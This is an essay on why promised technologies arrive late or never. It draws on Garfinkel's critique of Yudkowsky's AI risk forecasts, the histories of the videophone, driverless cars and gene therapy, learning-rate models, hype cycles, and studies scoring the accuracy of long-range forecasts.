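*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a 2022 essay by the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, argues that Yudkowsky's failed forecasts are a reason to give less weight to his views on AI risk. By then, Yudkowsky believed that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel's clearest examples are the 1999 nanotechnology forecast and a 2001 prediction that Yudkowsky's own small team would build an AI that surpassed humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". Garfinkel also criticises Yudkowsky's expectation in 2008 that a few insights and little computing power might be enough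 for such an AI, since recent progress has required enormous amounts of computing and data.

Garfinkel concludes that Yudkowsky tends to hold dramatic views with too much confidence, and that people should not defer to him more than to others who have thought about the subject for as long. Garfinkel still put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a few percent, which he called extremely high.

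Yudkowsky was very young when he held this belief about nanotechnology, and Garfinkel concedes that this may make the example unfair. He still thinks it is informative because Yudkowsky's later belief about AI was so similar. In both cases, Yudkowsky was unusually confident that a new technology would soon bring doom. Yudkowsky has also disavowed everything he wrote before 2003. Garfinkel responds that this retraction was mainly about having overlooked how hard it is to make AI safe, and did not address why Yudkowsky had been so confident in his forecasts.

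Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made a different objection in the comments. He argued that people who explore new subjects will inevitably make some bad predictions, while cautious people avoid mistakes by making few large claims. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky is overconfident, but would still give his general worldview considerable weight after correcting for that. Garfinkel replied that being an original thinker and assigning accurate probabilities are separate skills. This seems right, so Yudkowsky's early attention to AI risk is a good reason to read his arguments but not to adopt his probabilities.

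A more serious weakness is that the sample is small and selective. Garfinkel openly chose unfavourable examples and said a full review would make Yudkowsky look better. Like any list of notable failures, this one cannot show how often Yudkowsky was right.

The two forecasts also rest on different evidence. In 1999 nobody had built even a crude assembler, so Yudkowsky was extrapolating from designs and a few laboratory feats. Forecasters of advanced AI can now test systems that already do much of what they are predicting. The failed nanotechnology forecast is therefore better evidence about how far to trust Yudkowsky's confidence and dates than about whether AI is dangerous. It is even weaker evidence about Bostrom and the people surveyed in 2008, because Bostrom's ranking gave no arrival date and the survey covered the period up to 2100.

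## Which technologies arrived decades after they were promised?

Videophones, driverless cars and gene therapy each had confident promoters and a public failure, and each now works, as computer chess and machine translation eventually did. Most Americans have made a video call, but few have ridden in a driverless car and very few have had gene therapy. Nobody knows yet whether molecular assemblers will arrive late or never, which was once true of these technologies too.

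### The videophone

AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, showed its Picturephone at the 1964 New York World's Fair and opened public booths in three cities. A three-minute call cost $16 to $27, and few people paid it. The company then developed a version for offices and homes.

*The Picture of the Future*, a 1969 special issue of the magazine published by AT&T's Bell Labs, opens with a forecast by Julius Molnar, the laboratory's executive vice president. He predicted that before 2000 the Picturephone would "displace today's means of communication" and make many trips unnecessary. He also hoped for less crowded cities and an end to worsening traffic. He had some evidence, because Westinghouse was trying out 41 sets in its offices and its staff were enthusiastic.

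AT&T began commercial Picturephone service in Pittsburgh in July 1970, on schedule. Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion* gives the company's forecasts as 100,000 subscribers by 1975, a million by 1980 and three million by the mid-1980s. After a year, Pittsburgh had 33 sets. Engadget puts the national total in 1973 at about 450, and by July 1974 Pittsburgh had only five, according to an AT&T account quoted by BizTech Magazine (2017). AT&T had spent about half a billion dollars on development.

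Subscribers to the service paid $160 a month for 30 minutes of calls, or more than $5 a minute. The picture needed about 300 times as much bandwidth as the voice, so each set required three pairs of wires instead of one, with equipment every mile to correct the signal. The image was five inches and black and white, and subscribers had very few people to call.

A. Michael Noll, who had worked at both Bell Labs and AT&T, argued in 1992 that neither cost nor technology was the Picturephone's main problem. NYU Poly Archives' *The PicturePhone* quotes his view that people "simply didn't want it in their businesses or homes". When Noll asked lecture audiences, some people said they would like to see the person they were phoning, but hardly anyone wanted to be seen. He also thought that large companies distorted their market research to favour a product once senior managers had committed themselves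 to it.

Cheaper videophones also failed, which supports Noll's argument. AT&T tried again in 1992 with a $1,500 colour model that sold badly. But buyers still had to persuade their friends to buy one, so these failures do not show that people would refuse free video calls.

In the 2000s, computers and later phones had cameras and fast internet connections, and companies such as Skype offered free video calls. In Pew Research Center's *Video Calling and Video Chat* (2010), 19 percent of American adults said they had tried video calling. By 2021, after a year of pandemic restrictions, about 81 percent had made video calls.

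Adoption could accelerate because a video call needs two willing people. If a share *p* of the population makes video calls, then in a randomly chosen pair the chance that both people do is

*p*²

When 19 percent of people had made a video call, both people had made one in fewer than 4 percent of random pairs. At 81 percent, both had in 66 percent of pairs, so a fourfold rise in users produced an 18-fold rise in possible connections. People do not choose whom to call at random, which explains why the first enthusiasts included scattered families and expatriates who could agree to use the same program.

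AT&T put the Picturephone on sale when it said it would, but mass adoption came late. The number of Americans making video calls probably passed three million in the mid-2000s, about 20 years after AT&T had predicted. Molnar's larger forecast also came true about 20 years late, and only in part. Video calls have replaced many meetings and business trips, but people still make voice calls, and cities are still crowded.

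### The driverless car

General Motors promised driverless cars at the 1939 New York World's Fair. Visitors to its Futurama exhibit sat in moving chairs above a model of America in 1960, where radio control kept cars a safe distance apart on wide motorways. In the late 1950s the company and the electronics manufacturer RCA steered test cars along cables buried in the road. In 1997 a line of Buicks followed magnets set into a motorway near San Diego.

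These demonstrations worked, but they depended on special roads. Governments had no reason to rebuild motorways for cars that nobody owned, nor did drivers have a reason to buy cars that could steer themselves only on a test track. Engineers solved this problem by building cars that could steer themselves on ordinary roads. In a 2004 desert race organised by the Pentagon's research agency, the best vehicle covered just over 7 miles of a roughly 140-mile course. Eighteen months later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course.

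Google began its driverless car project, now the company Waymo, in 2009. In 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use the technology within five years. Other forecasts soon followed:

- Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said in December 2015 that complete autonomy was about two years away. In 2019 he predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road by the following year.
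- Ford said in 2016 that it would mass-produce a car without a steering wheel for ride-hailing services by 2021.
- John Zimmer, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, said in 2016 that driverless cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years. He expected private car ownership to all but end in major US cities by 2025.
- General Motors said in 2017 that it would launch a large driverless taxi service in 2019.

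Machine learning had recently made computers much better at recognising objects, so the optimism had a basis. But driving in ordinary conditions is a poor test of whether a car can handle rare ones. Americans suffer roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven. If a driverless car were exactly as dangerous, the chance that it would drive *n* miles without a death would be

e^(−*rn*), where *r* = 1.2 × 10⁻⁸

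Self-driving cars that were only as safe as human drivers would have about a 5 percent chance of going 250 million miles without a death. A company would therefore have to drive about that far without a death to be reasonably sure, from deaths alone, that its cars were safer than people. By mid-2015, Google's cars had driven themselves about one million miles. Forecasters could see that the cars usually drove well, but could not yet know how often the cars would fail dangerously.

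Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the Phoenix area in October 2020. Ford closed its driverless venture in 2022 without selling the promised car. General Motors' subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco that year, but lost its permit in 2023 after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian. General Motors stopped funding the service in 2024. Tesla started its own taxi service in 2025, at first with an employee in each car.

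Waymo now provides more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Most of that total appears in a public regulator's data. Hubbard (2026) uses that data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* to calculate that Waymo averaged about 357,000 rides a week in California in September. Its cars drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger.

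According to Waymo's safety figures, its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles to June 2026. Injury crashes are far more common than deaths, so they can show a difference in safety much sooner. But Bryan Reimer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven by older versions. He also objects to the word "autonomous", because remote staff help the cars when they get stuck.

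Motorways have proved harder, although General Motors imagined automating them first. On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on a motorway south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November California barred the company's driverless cars from motorways as an "imminent hazard", and Waymo then stopped driverless motorway trips nationwide. It had made similar changes after incidents in May, but they had not solved the problem. Waymo says nobody was hurt and no cars collided. It had offered motorway trips in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

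The driverless car became a product 60 years after the Futurama date but only about three years after Brin's. It has not yet reached mass adoption. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that a November recall covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles, less than half a percent of the fleet Musk expected from Tesla by 2020. Waymo's vehicles have driven a total of 270 million miles over several years, a distance Americans together drive in about 45 minutes.

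### Gene therapy

Many inherited diseases occur because a patient's cells lack a working copy of one gene. In gene therapy, doctors add a working copy, usually by packing it into a virus stripped of its harmful parts. The carrier is called a vector.

The first approved gene therapy trial began at the US National Institutes of Health in September 1990. Its first patient, four-year-old Ashanthi DeSilva, had a gene defect that left her with almost no immune system. Doctors led by W. French Anderson and Michael Blaese took immune cells from her blood, used a virus to insert a working copy of the gene, and returned the cells. Her health improved, but she also kept taking a drug that replaced the missing enzyme, so nobody could tell how much the new gene had helped.

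Researchers then started more than 100 gene therapy trials. In 1995 a review for the National Institutes of Health found that none had clearly shown a benefit to patients, and criticised scientists and companies for overselling the results. In 1999 Anderson still predicted that within 20 years gene therapy would be one of the treatments for virtually every disease.

That September, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a trial at the University of Pennsylvania. He had a mild form of a liver disease, which he controlled with diet and drugs. He had volunteered to help researchers develop a treatment for babies with the severe form. His immune system reacted violently to the vector, and he died four days after receiving it. Investigators found that the researchers had not properly reported earlier patients' side effects, and that the consent form did not mention monkeys that had died after receiving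 similar vectors. The government halted the university's gene therapy trials.

The first clear success came soon afterwards. From 1999, doctors in Paris, and later in London, treated 20 boys with another severe immune disorder, and most gained working immune systems. But the vector inserted the new gene at unpredictable places in the patients' DNA, sometimes beside a gene that can cause cancer. Five of the boys developed leukaemia, and one of them died.

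Researchers spent much of the next decade on better vectors. Some treatments now use a small virus that provokes a weaker immune reaction, while others use one less likely to switch on cancer genes. Doctors also learned to modify blood-producing stem cells so that the correction would last. By 2025, researchers had reported on 62 children with DeSilva's disease who received a newer treatment. All survived, and the treatment restored the immune system in 59 of them.

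China approved a gene therapy for cancer in 2003, although many foreign scientists doubted the evidence for it. Europe approved its first gene therapy, Glybera, in 2012, priced at around $1 million. Its maker withdrew it five years later, after almost nobody had bought it. The US approved its first gene therapies in 2017.

If a new drug normally takes about ten years to go from first trial to market, gene therapy should have arrived around 2000. By that standard, it was 12 years late in Europe and 17 years late in the United States. This comparison favors the early promoters, because gene therapy was a new type of medicine.

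By 2025, regulators worldwide had approved roughly three dozen gene therapies, counting treatments that modify a patient's cells outside the body. The most widely used modify immune cells to attack blood cancers, and tens of thousands of people have received them. Far fewer people have received treatments for inherited diseases, partly because of their prices. A treatment for a fatal childhood brain disease cost $4.25 million when it went on sale in the United States in 2024, and one for sickle cell disease costs $2.2 million. At that price, treating the roughly 100,000 Americans with sickle cell disease would cost $220 billion, about half the country's annual spending on prescription drugs.

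Some companies cannot find enough buyers even for treatments that work. Pfizer stopped selling a $3.5 million therapy for haemophilia in 2025, less than a year after its US approval, because of weak demand. Anderson's forecast is about seven years overdue, and most diseases still have no approved gene therapy.

| Technology | Product delay | Mass adoption delay |
|---|---|---|
| Videophone | None (1970) | About 20 years |
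| Driverless car, from Futurama | 60 years (1960 to 2020) | At least 66 years |
| Driverless car, from 2010s forecasts | About 3 years (2017 to 2020) | At least 5 years |
| Gene therapy | 12 years in Europe, 17 in the US | At least 7 years |

### Could anyone have told "late" from "never"?

During each of these stalls, an observer could have checked whether the components were still improving, whether anyone was still investing, and whether the goal violated a known physical law. All three technologies would have passed, but so would fusion power and flying cars, which still haven't arrived. Cold fusion would have failed the physical law check. These checks can therefore rule out some hopeless ideas, but they can't show which of the others will succeed.

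Investment was a particularly poor guide to when a technology would arrive. AT&T kept returning to the videophone for decades before the public wanted it, while Ford and General Motors abandoned driverless taxis as Waymo's service was growing. Investors react to the same failures and headlines as everyone else, so their decisions add little independent evidence.

Better components matter most when they remove the main obstacle, and observers may disagree about what that obstacle is. Carey and Elton's *When Media Are New* (2010) reports that the cost of equipping a videoconferencing room fell about 100-fold between the early 1980s and the mid-1990s. Business use stayed far below expectations. Carey and Elton concluded that video would not be in high demand for most business purposes, "however inexpensive and well designed the system". Their conclusion was reasonable after 25 years of falling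 prices and disappointing use, but it was wrong within about ten years. The pandemic, which they could not have foreseen, sped up the change.

A more useful sign may be a small group of people who already depend on the technology despite its flaws. In the 1970s AT&T tested Picturephones in the criminal justice system in Phoenix, where lawyers used them to talk to prisoners. Carey and Elton write that the city was ready to pay to keep them, but AT&T thought the market was too small. More than a decade before Europe approved a gene therapy product, the treatment of boys in Paris and London showed that gene therapy could save lives. Fusion and molecular assemblers have never had such users.

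Concorde also had loyal users, but supersonic travel did not spread. Its fuel use came mostly from the physics of supersonic flight and would not fall much with time, whereas the cost of sending video fell enormously. A rule requiring both real users and a falling cost would have favoured eventual success for the videophone but not for supersonic travel. This rule comes from a few cases whose outcomes are already known, so it deserves only modest trust, and it would not have predicted when a technology would arrive.

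### Why neither side was right

A late arrival does not vindicate the original forecaster, because people act on the date as well as the idea. Money AT&T spent in 1970 would have had to return almost 11 times as much by 2005 to match an investment earning 7 percent a year (1.07³⁵). The company gained little from the eventual success because other firms provided the software and the devices. A treatment approved in 2017 came too late for a child born in 1990 with a fatal genetic disease.

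Skeptics who said videophones would never catch on were no more accurate than the people who promised them. Invention & Technology called the Picturephone the technology of the future, adding "always has been, always will be". Noll was right to doubt AT&T's 1992 videophone in particular. But his reason, that people do not want to be seen, implied that cheaper and better videophones would fail too, and most people now accept being seen on calls at least some of the time.

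A technology's eventual arrival does not vindicate a forecast that got the date wrong, because by that standard no forecast of a possible technology could ever be shown to be wrong. Nor does a long delay show that a technology will never arrive, since people did eventually start making video calls. During the stalls, the evidence supported the claim that the technology would not arrive by the predicted date, and even people who accepted this tended to choose dates that were too early. After the Pittsburgh launch failed, AT&T conceded that most homes would probably not use Picturephones until the 1990s, which was still at least ten years too early.

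## What makes promised technologies stall?

Promoters of fusion power, videophones and supersonic airliners all promised too much too soon, but the technologies stalled for different reasons. Six causes explain most of the delays and failures: physical limits, cost, regulation, weak demand, missing complementary technologies, and research that was harder than it looked. A complementary technology is one that another invention needs in order to be useful, as free video calls need fast internet connections. The causes assigned in the table are judgements, and informed people dispute most of them.

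| Case | Main cause | Secondary causes | Dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion power | Hard research | Cost, lack of money | Many fusion researchers put money first |
| Cold fusion | Physical limits | None | Remaining proponents say the effect is real |
| Flying cars | Physical limits | Cost, regulation | Hall puts regulation first |
| Nuclear power | Cost | Weak demand, regulation | How much of the cost regulation caused |
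| Supersonic airliners | Physical limits | Regulation, weak demand | How many more would have sold without the overland ban |
| Early AI | Hard research | Missing complements (fast computers, data) | How much faster computers alone would have helped |
| Molecular assemblers | Hard research | Lack of money | Smalley blamed physical limits |
| Videophones | Missing complements (cheap bandwidth) | Cost, weak demand | Noll put weak demand first |
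| Driverless cars | Hard research | Missing complements, regulation | Little |
| Gene therapy | Hard research | Cost | Little |

Hard research is the main cause in five of the ten cases, and regulation in none. The cases are a biased sample, so the counts can't show how common each cause is in general. Hard research can mislead forecasters. Suppose a technology depends on solving five independent problems by a certain date, and each has an 80 percent chance of being solved in time. Someone who looks at any one problem will feel confident, but the chance of solving all five is only 33 percent (0.8⁵).

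Some causes are hard to separate. Cold fusion is the only technology here that physical limits ruled out, but they also made supersonic airliners expensive to fuel. Cost also affects demand, as it did for the videophone.

### How learning rates work

Manufacturers usually get better at making something as they make more of it. The learning rate is the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. If the cost starts at *C*₀ and the learning rate is *r*, the cost after *d* doublings is

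*C* = *C*₀ × (1 − *r*)^*d*

A typical rate is 20 percent, according to McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*. At that rate, a tenfold fall in cost requires 0.8^*d* = 0.1, so

*d* = log 0.1 ÷ log 0.8 ≈ 10.3 doublings

Cumulative output must therefore grow by a factor of 2^10.3, or roughly 1,300. A company that has made 1,000 solar panels would need to reach a total of 1.3 million, which a large modern factory can produce in a few months. But a company that has built ten large reactors would need to reach 13,000, about 30 times as many as now operate worldwide.

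Small differences in the learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls with each doubling of cumulative output, greatly affect how much must be produced to bring costs down. At 10 percent, a tenfold fall in cost takes about 22 doublings, or nearly four million times the initial output. At 5 percent, it takes about 45 doublings, which no manufacturer of anything large could achieve.

Forecasts of cheap fusion power depend on costs falling quickly as more plants are built. In *Too cheap to meter? A stochastic analysis of projected future fusion costs*, Böhnlein, Böse and colleagues (2026) collected cost estimates from 56 studies. For magnetic fusion, the average estimate was $12,592 per kilowatt for a first plant and $6,086 for a tenth, in 2018 dollars. Going from one plant to ten is only 3.3 doublings, so costs would have to fall by about 20 percent with each doubling. Fission costs have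 fallen by between 2 and 15 percent per doubling, depending on the country and design, and in some cases have risen. At 5 percent, the tenth fusion plant would still cost about $10,600 per kilowatt. The comparison is a little unfair to fusion, because the first-plant estimates include very high figures for two non-commercial reactors, ITER and a planned Chinese test reactor.

Mass-producing small parts lowers their cost, but may not lower it enough. In the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024), John Holdren, who was President Obama's science adviser and began working on fusion in the 1960s, writes that the National Ignition Facility's fuel pellets for laser fusion cost around $10,000 each when he last checked. A power plant would need them for a few cents. A plant firing ten shots a second would use about 315 million pellets a year.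 If the cost fell 20 percent each time total production doubled, the 28 doublings needed to get from one pellet to 315 million would bring it down to about $19. If each shot released 100 megajoules, the electricity from it would be worth only about $1. Laser fusion therefore needs a completely different way of making pellets.

### Why complex designs improve slowly

McNerney and colleagues built a simple mathematical model of why learning rates differ. In the model, engineers pick a component at random and try a new version, which also changes the cost of every component connected to it. They keep the change only if the total cost of these components falls.

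Suppose each component's cost can be anywhere between 0 and 1, and engineers have already brought them all down to 0.1. If a change affects only one component, a random attempt succeeds one time in 10. If it affects three, all three new costs must add up to less than 0.3, which happens about one time in 222. If it affects ten, the odds are one in 3.6 million. In the simplest version of the model, where each change affects *d* components, the long-run learning rate is

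1 − 2^(−1/*d*)

The formula gives 50 percent for one component, 21 percent for three and 7 percent for ten. It assumes that engineers make attempts in proportion to how much they produce. It also assumes that they choose changes at random, which real engineers don't do, so the exact numbers matter less than the pattern.

Climateer's *Which Technologies Have Learning Curves?* suggests that nuclear plants improve slowly partly because they have so many parts that improving one makes little difference. In the model, having many parts delays rapid improvement but doesn't change the long-run rate, which depends on how tightly the parts are connected. One badly connected part can hold back the whole design, so costs stay flat for long periods and then drop suddenly.

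Data on real technologies broadly support the model. In *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (2020), Wilson, Grubler and colleagues compared energy technologies of very different sizes and found that smaller ones had higher learning rates and spread faster. In the 350 electricity projects they examined, cost overruns tended to get worse with size for nuclear, hydroelectric and fuel-burning plants, but not for solar and wind farms, because a large solar farm is mostly more copies of the same panel.

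Unit size explained only about a third of the variation in learning rates and less than a quarter of the variation in how fast technologies spread. Cars are small, but they spread slowly because they needed new roads and changed how people lived. Nuclear power had a negative learning rate, meaning its costs rose with experience, but it still spread where governments strongly supported it.

A second influence is customization, or how much builders must adapt each unit to its site or user. Malhotra and Schmidt (2020), in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, reviewed published learning rates and argued that customization and design complexity together explain why the rates differ. Solar panels, LED lights and electric vehicles were on track to meet climate targets, while nuclear power, biomass power and carbon capture were not. IIT Delhi, Malhotra's university, explains that engineers can't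 easily simulate a very complex product or test it in a laboratory, so each improvement takes a long time.

Solar power shows how wrong a pessimist can be about a technology with the right design. In 1979 President Carter set a goal of getting 20 percent of US energy from solar and other renewable sources by 2000. The actual share in 2000 was about 6 percent, with almost none of it from solar panels, and solar power could easily have been listed as a failed promise. Panels now cost less than 1 percent of what they did in the mid-1970s. According to Energy Innovation, a US think tank, Oxford researchers found that low-carbon technologies had improved faster than bodies such as the International Energy Agency projected.

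A learning rate is only a correlation. Production, research and time all increase together, so the curve can't show how much of the fall in cost came from making more panels. EDF, an American environmental group, cites evidence that research can keep lowering costs long after a product goes on sale. According to a summary by IIIEE, an institute at Lund University in Sweden, Lena Neij and Gregory Nemet found that as low-carbon hardware gets cheaper, the cost of putting it into use makes up a growing share of the total. Workers in each place have to learn for themselves how to put it into use.

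### How to test whether regulation is to blame

If a technology failed to spread even where rules were looser, or if its costs rose before the rules became stricter, something other than regulation was probably the main reason it stalled.

Regulation doesn't explain the failure of flying cars well, because they haven't spread in any country and American sales of private planes collapsed long before the rules that Hall blames most. It doesn't explain gene therapy's delay well either. China approved a treatment nine years before Europe did, but gene therapy didn't become common in China. Regulation did influence where driverless taxis began, since Waymo opened its first public service in Arizona, which had unusually light rules. But strict rules can't explain why Google's Sergey Brin was wrong to forecast driverless taxis by 2017, because no country had a public service by then.

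The evidence from nuclear power on whether regulation makes technologies stall is mixed. Nuclear power did better in France, South Korea and China than in the United States, but those countries had steadier rules, not necessarily looser ones. American plants begun in the late 1960s already ran far over their cost estimates, and most of the new official guides came later. But many of those plants were still under construction in the early 1970s, so the new guides may have added to their costs. Regulation was probably an important cause of later cost increases but not the original one.

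Regulation can't explain why fusion power has failed to arrive over the past 70 years, but it could delay future plants. In *Maturing the Design*, Kempton and Waldon (2024) discuss STEP, a prototype fusion plant planned in Britain. They call fusion regulation "a nascent space" whose practical application is untested. They worry that people will fall back on habits from fission, which has different hazards, and restrict the design too much.

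The test has weaknesses. A small country with loose rules may not have enough customers to support a manufacturer. Companies also react to rules they expect, as airlines may have done when they gave up their options on Concorde.

### Why promises are inflated

Funk (2019) argues in *What's Behind Technological Hype?* that almost everyone who talks publicly about a new technology gains from optimism. Start-ups need investors, and consultants win clients by telling them that their existing methods will soon be obsolete. University press offices often imply that a product is close when the researchers know it is years or decades away. News sites attract more readers by reporting a revolution than by reporting a modest improvement.

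Funk, a consultant who used to teach the economics of new technologies, gives nanotechnology as an example. In 2001 the US National Science Foundation forecast a market worth $1 trillion by 2015. The forecast helped to justify more than $20 billion in government support, which nobody had to return when the forecast failed. Funk contrasts the forecast with 2019 sales of graphene and carbon nanotubes, which were well below $5 billion. This comparison exaggerates the error, because those two materials are only part of nanotechnology.

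Promises can become inflated even if every researcher is honest. Suppose ten teams estimate how long a reactor will take, the true answer is 20 years, and their estimates are typically off by about five years in either direction. The shortest of the ten estimates will be about 12 years on average. If a funder or a newspaper publicizes that estimate because it is the most exciting, the public will expect the reactor about eight years too early.

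Forecasts can lose their conditions when people repeat them. The American fusion planners of 1976 gave a separate date for each possible budget, but people who joke about fusion seldom mention the budgets. Suppose planners believe a plant has an 80 percent chance of running by a certain date with full funding and almost no chance without it. If the chance of full funding is one in four, the overall chance is only about 20 percent. A headline that gives the date without the condition turns a reasonable forecast into a bad one, and planners who want the money have little reason to correct it.

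Kemfert (2026), an energy economist and one of Böhnlein's co-authors, says that the promises about fusion are really about "competition for scarce research funds". That is probably part of the explanation, but critics compete for the same budgets, and Kemfert wants governments to prioritize energy storage. Incentives also don't explain every error. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) describes an American fusion experiment, the National Compact Stellarator Experiment, whose early cost estimates had passed an outside review. Costs rose sharply because its planners had badly underestimated how hard it would be to manufacture parts nobody had made before, and the project was cancelled.

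Sociologists study these promises in a field called the sociology of expectations, whose central idea is that a forecast can change what it describes. In the 1990s the Dutch sociologist Harro van Lente described a cycle in which researchers make a promise, funders accept it, and the researchers are then required to meet it. *The role of expectation in innovation evolution* (Shi and Herniman, 2023) reviews later work in the field, including Kornelia Konrad's finding that shared expectations give companies, researchers and officials a common reference point, so that they can work towards the same goal without a central plan.

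Some hype may be useful. Carmakers won't build hydrogen cars without filling stations, and nobody will build the stations without cars. Bakker and Budde, in *Technological hype and disappointment*, found that excitement about hydrogen can break this deadlock. It started a real race to innovate, but also a race to make the boldest claims. Holdren, however, argues that premature investment in fusion could lock companies into designs that will never work and so delay eventual success. Both can be right, since hype can raise money for a field while sending much of it to the wrong projects.

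People who spot inflated promises can still misjudge which technologies will succeed. Funk suggested judging a new technology by similar older ones, and used magnetically levitated trains to argue against hyperloop, a plan to send passengers through tubes at very high speed. That judgment was sound, and the best-known hyperloop company closed in 2023. But Funk also counted solar power and electric vehicles as overhyped, and wrote that outside information technology, and perhaps batteries, few technologies were improving fast enough to justify long-term optimism. Solar panels, however, had been improving that fast for 40 years.

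### Does hype follow a cycle?

In 1995 the consultancy Gartner introduced the "hype cycle", a curve that supposedly describes how expectations of a new technology change. Excitement raises them to a "peak of inflated expectations", after which they fall into a "trough of disillusionment" and then recover slowly until the technology reaches a "plateau of productivity". Many companies use Gartner's annual charts to decide when to invest.

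Researchers who have tested the hype cycle model have mostly been critical of it. In *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach* (2010), Steinert and Leifer examined Gartner's energy charts from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies. For three of them, including solar panels, they compared Gartner's placements with counts of news articles and internet searches, and concluded that they "must strongly criticize the existing approach". In *The hype cycle model* (2016), Dedehayir and Steinert looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases and found inconsistencies. In *Comparing technological hype cycles* (2013), van Lente, Spitters and Peine found that internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors had all attracted hype, but that its pattern varied a lot.

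The main contrary evidence is a 2020 study by Jari Kaivo-oja. According to *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025), it covered 151 emerging technologies and found that most passed through all five stages of the cycle. Researchers may disagree partly because they measure different things. Shi and Herniman point out that the vertical axis of the curve sometimes stands for expectations and sometimes for visibility, and a technology can get heavy news coverage because it is failing.

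The hype cycle's most doubtful claim is that technologies recover after the trough. The investor Michael Mullany reviewed 20 years of Gartner's charts, and his firm, Icon Ventures, says the predictions held up "not that well". *Worth Reading* (2020), a blog post about the review, lists some of its lessons, including that many technologies die, others make progress when nobody is looking, and people failed to notice some major technologies even as they became mainstream. A company looking at the curve in the 1990s could not have told that gene therapy would recover from its trough and cold fusion would not.

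Generative AI has not followed Gartner's curve so far. *Has the AI hype peaked?*, from the Spanish business school Esade, reports that media attention has fluctuated but growth has stayed strong and investment has kept rising, possibly because companies improve their products so often. This is evidence against the claim that the peak has already passed. It is much weaker evidence about whether a peak will come, because investment also rises before a peak and the curve doesn't specify how long any stage should last.

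## How accurate have long-range technology forecasts been?

Researchers who have checked old technology forecasts report success rates from 14 to 76 percent. Their collections include ordinary forecasts as well as famous ones, so they are a better source of base rates than the history of fusion or flying cars. But the researchers chose different forecasts and defined success differently, which probably explains much of the variation.

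### Five attempts to keep score

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 innovations as "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright had eight experts judge the list for *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). According to Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016), they rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), and an average of 2 or lower counted as accurate. About 45 percent of the forecasts met that standard. The rate was about 80 percent in computing and communication, but no more than half in each of the other eight fields. The experts gave some of their best ratings to inexpensive worldwide communication and the spread of computers in business, and some of their worst to human hibernation and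 mining with nuclear explosives.

Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better, since they wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the forecasts. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations and gave them even odds "give or take a factor of five", or a chance of between about 17 and 83 percent. Muehlhauser infers that they gave each of the main 100 a better than 83 percent chance.

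Fye and colleagues (2013) checked about 300 technology forecasts for the US Defense Department. They counted a forecast as successful if its date was off by no more than 30 percent of the forecast's horizon. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) summarises the results as 38 to 39 percent success up to ten years ahead and only 14 percent beyond that. Mullins, who had worked on the 2013 study, applied the same rule to 435 long-range forecasts, which also covered subjects such as population and the economy. About 35 percent succeeded, and the horizon made almost no difference. The rate was 34 percent at ten years, 33 percent at 11 to 20 years and 36 percent beyond 20.

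Kott and Perconti, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. Their five sources included a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten army scientists scored the forecasts for accuracy from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.76.

The Japanese government has surveyed experts about every five years since around 1970, asking which technologies will arrive over the next 30 years. It uses the Delphi method, in which the same experts answer a questionnaire several times. *過去の予測調査に挙げられた科学技術は実現したのか* (2010), from the government's science-policy institute, NISTEP, reports that about 70 percent of the topics in the first five surveys had arrived in some form. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), from Japan's Institute for Future Engineering (未来工学研究所), gives the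 share that had fully arrived about 20 years after each survey as 28 percent for the first survey and 10 percent for the fifth, although some of those topics were not yet due.

| Forecasts | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations (1967) | Good average rating from judges | About 45% |
| About 300 technology forecasts (2013 study) | Date within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
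| 435 long-range forecasts (2018 study) | Date within 30% of the horizon | 35% |
| 81 military forecasts (1990s) | Working system by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
| Five Japanese surveys (1970–1991) | Arrived at least in part | About 70% |

### How the 30 percent rule works

The rule allows an error in either direction, which gives a ten-year forecast a six-year window and a thirty-year forecast an 18-year window. Mullins's steady success rate therefore doesn't mean that people can predict dates thirty years ahead as precisely as ten. A forecast also fails under the rule if the technology arrives far ahead of its predicted date.

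In a 2019 report for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser, who commissioned Mullins's study, objects that the study treats every forecast as a prediction of when something will first happen. One 1972 forecast in the data was that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The level was about 370 in 2000 and reached 380 in 2005. Read literally, the forecast was wrong. A judge who gave partial credit would score it as nearly perfect, since it was off by less than 3 percent. The 30 percent rule counts it as a complete success, because it allows a 28-year forecast to be off by up to 8.4 years.

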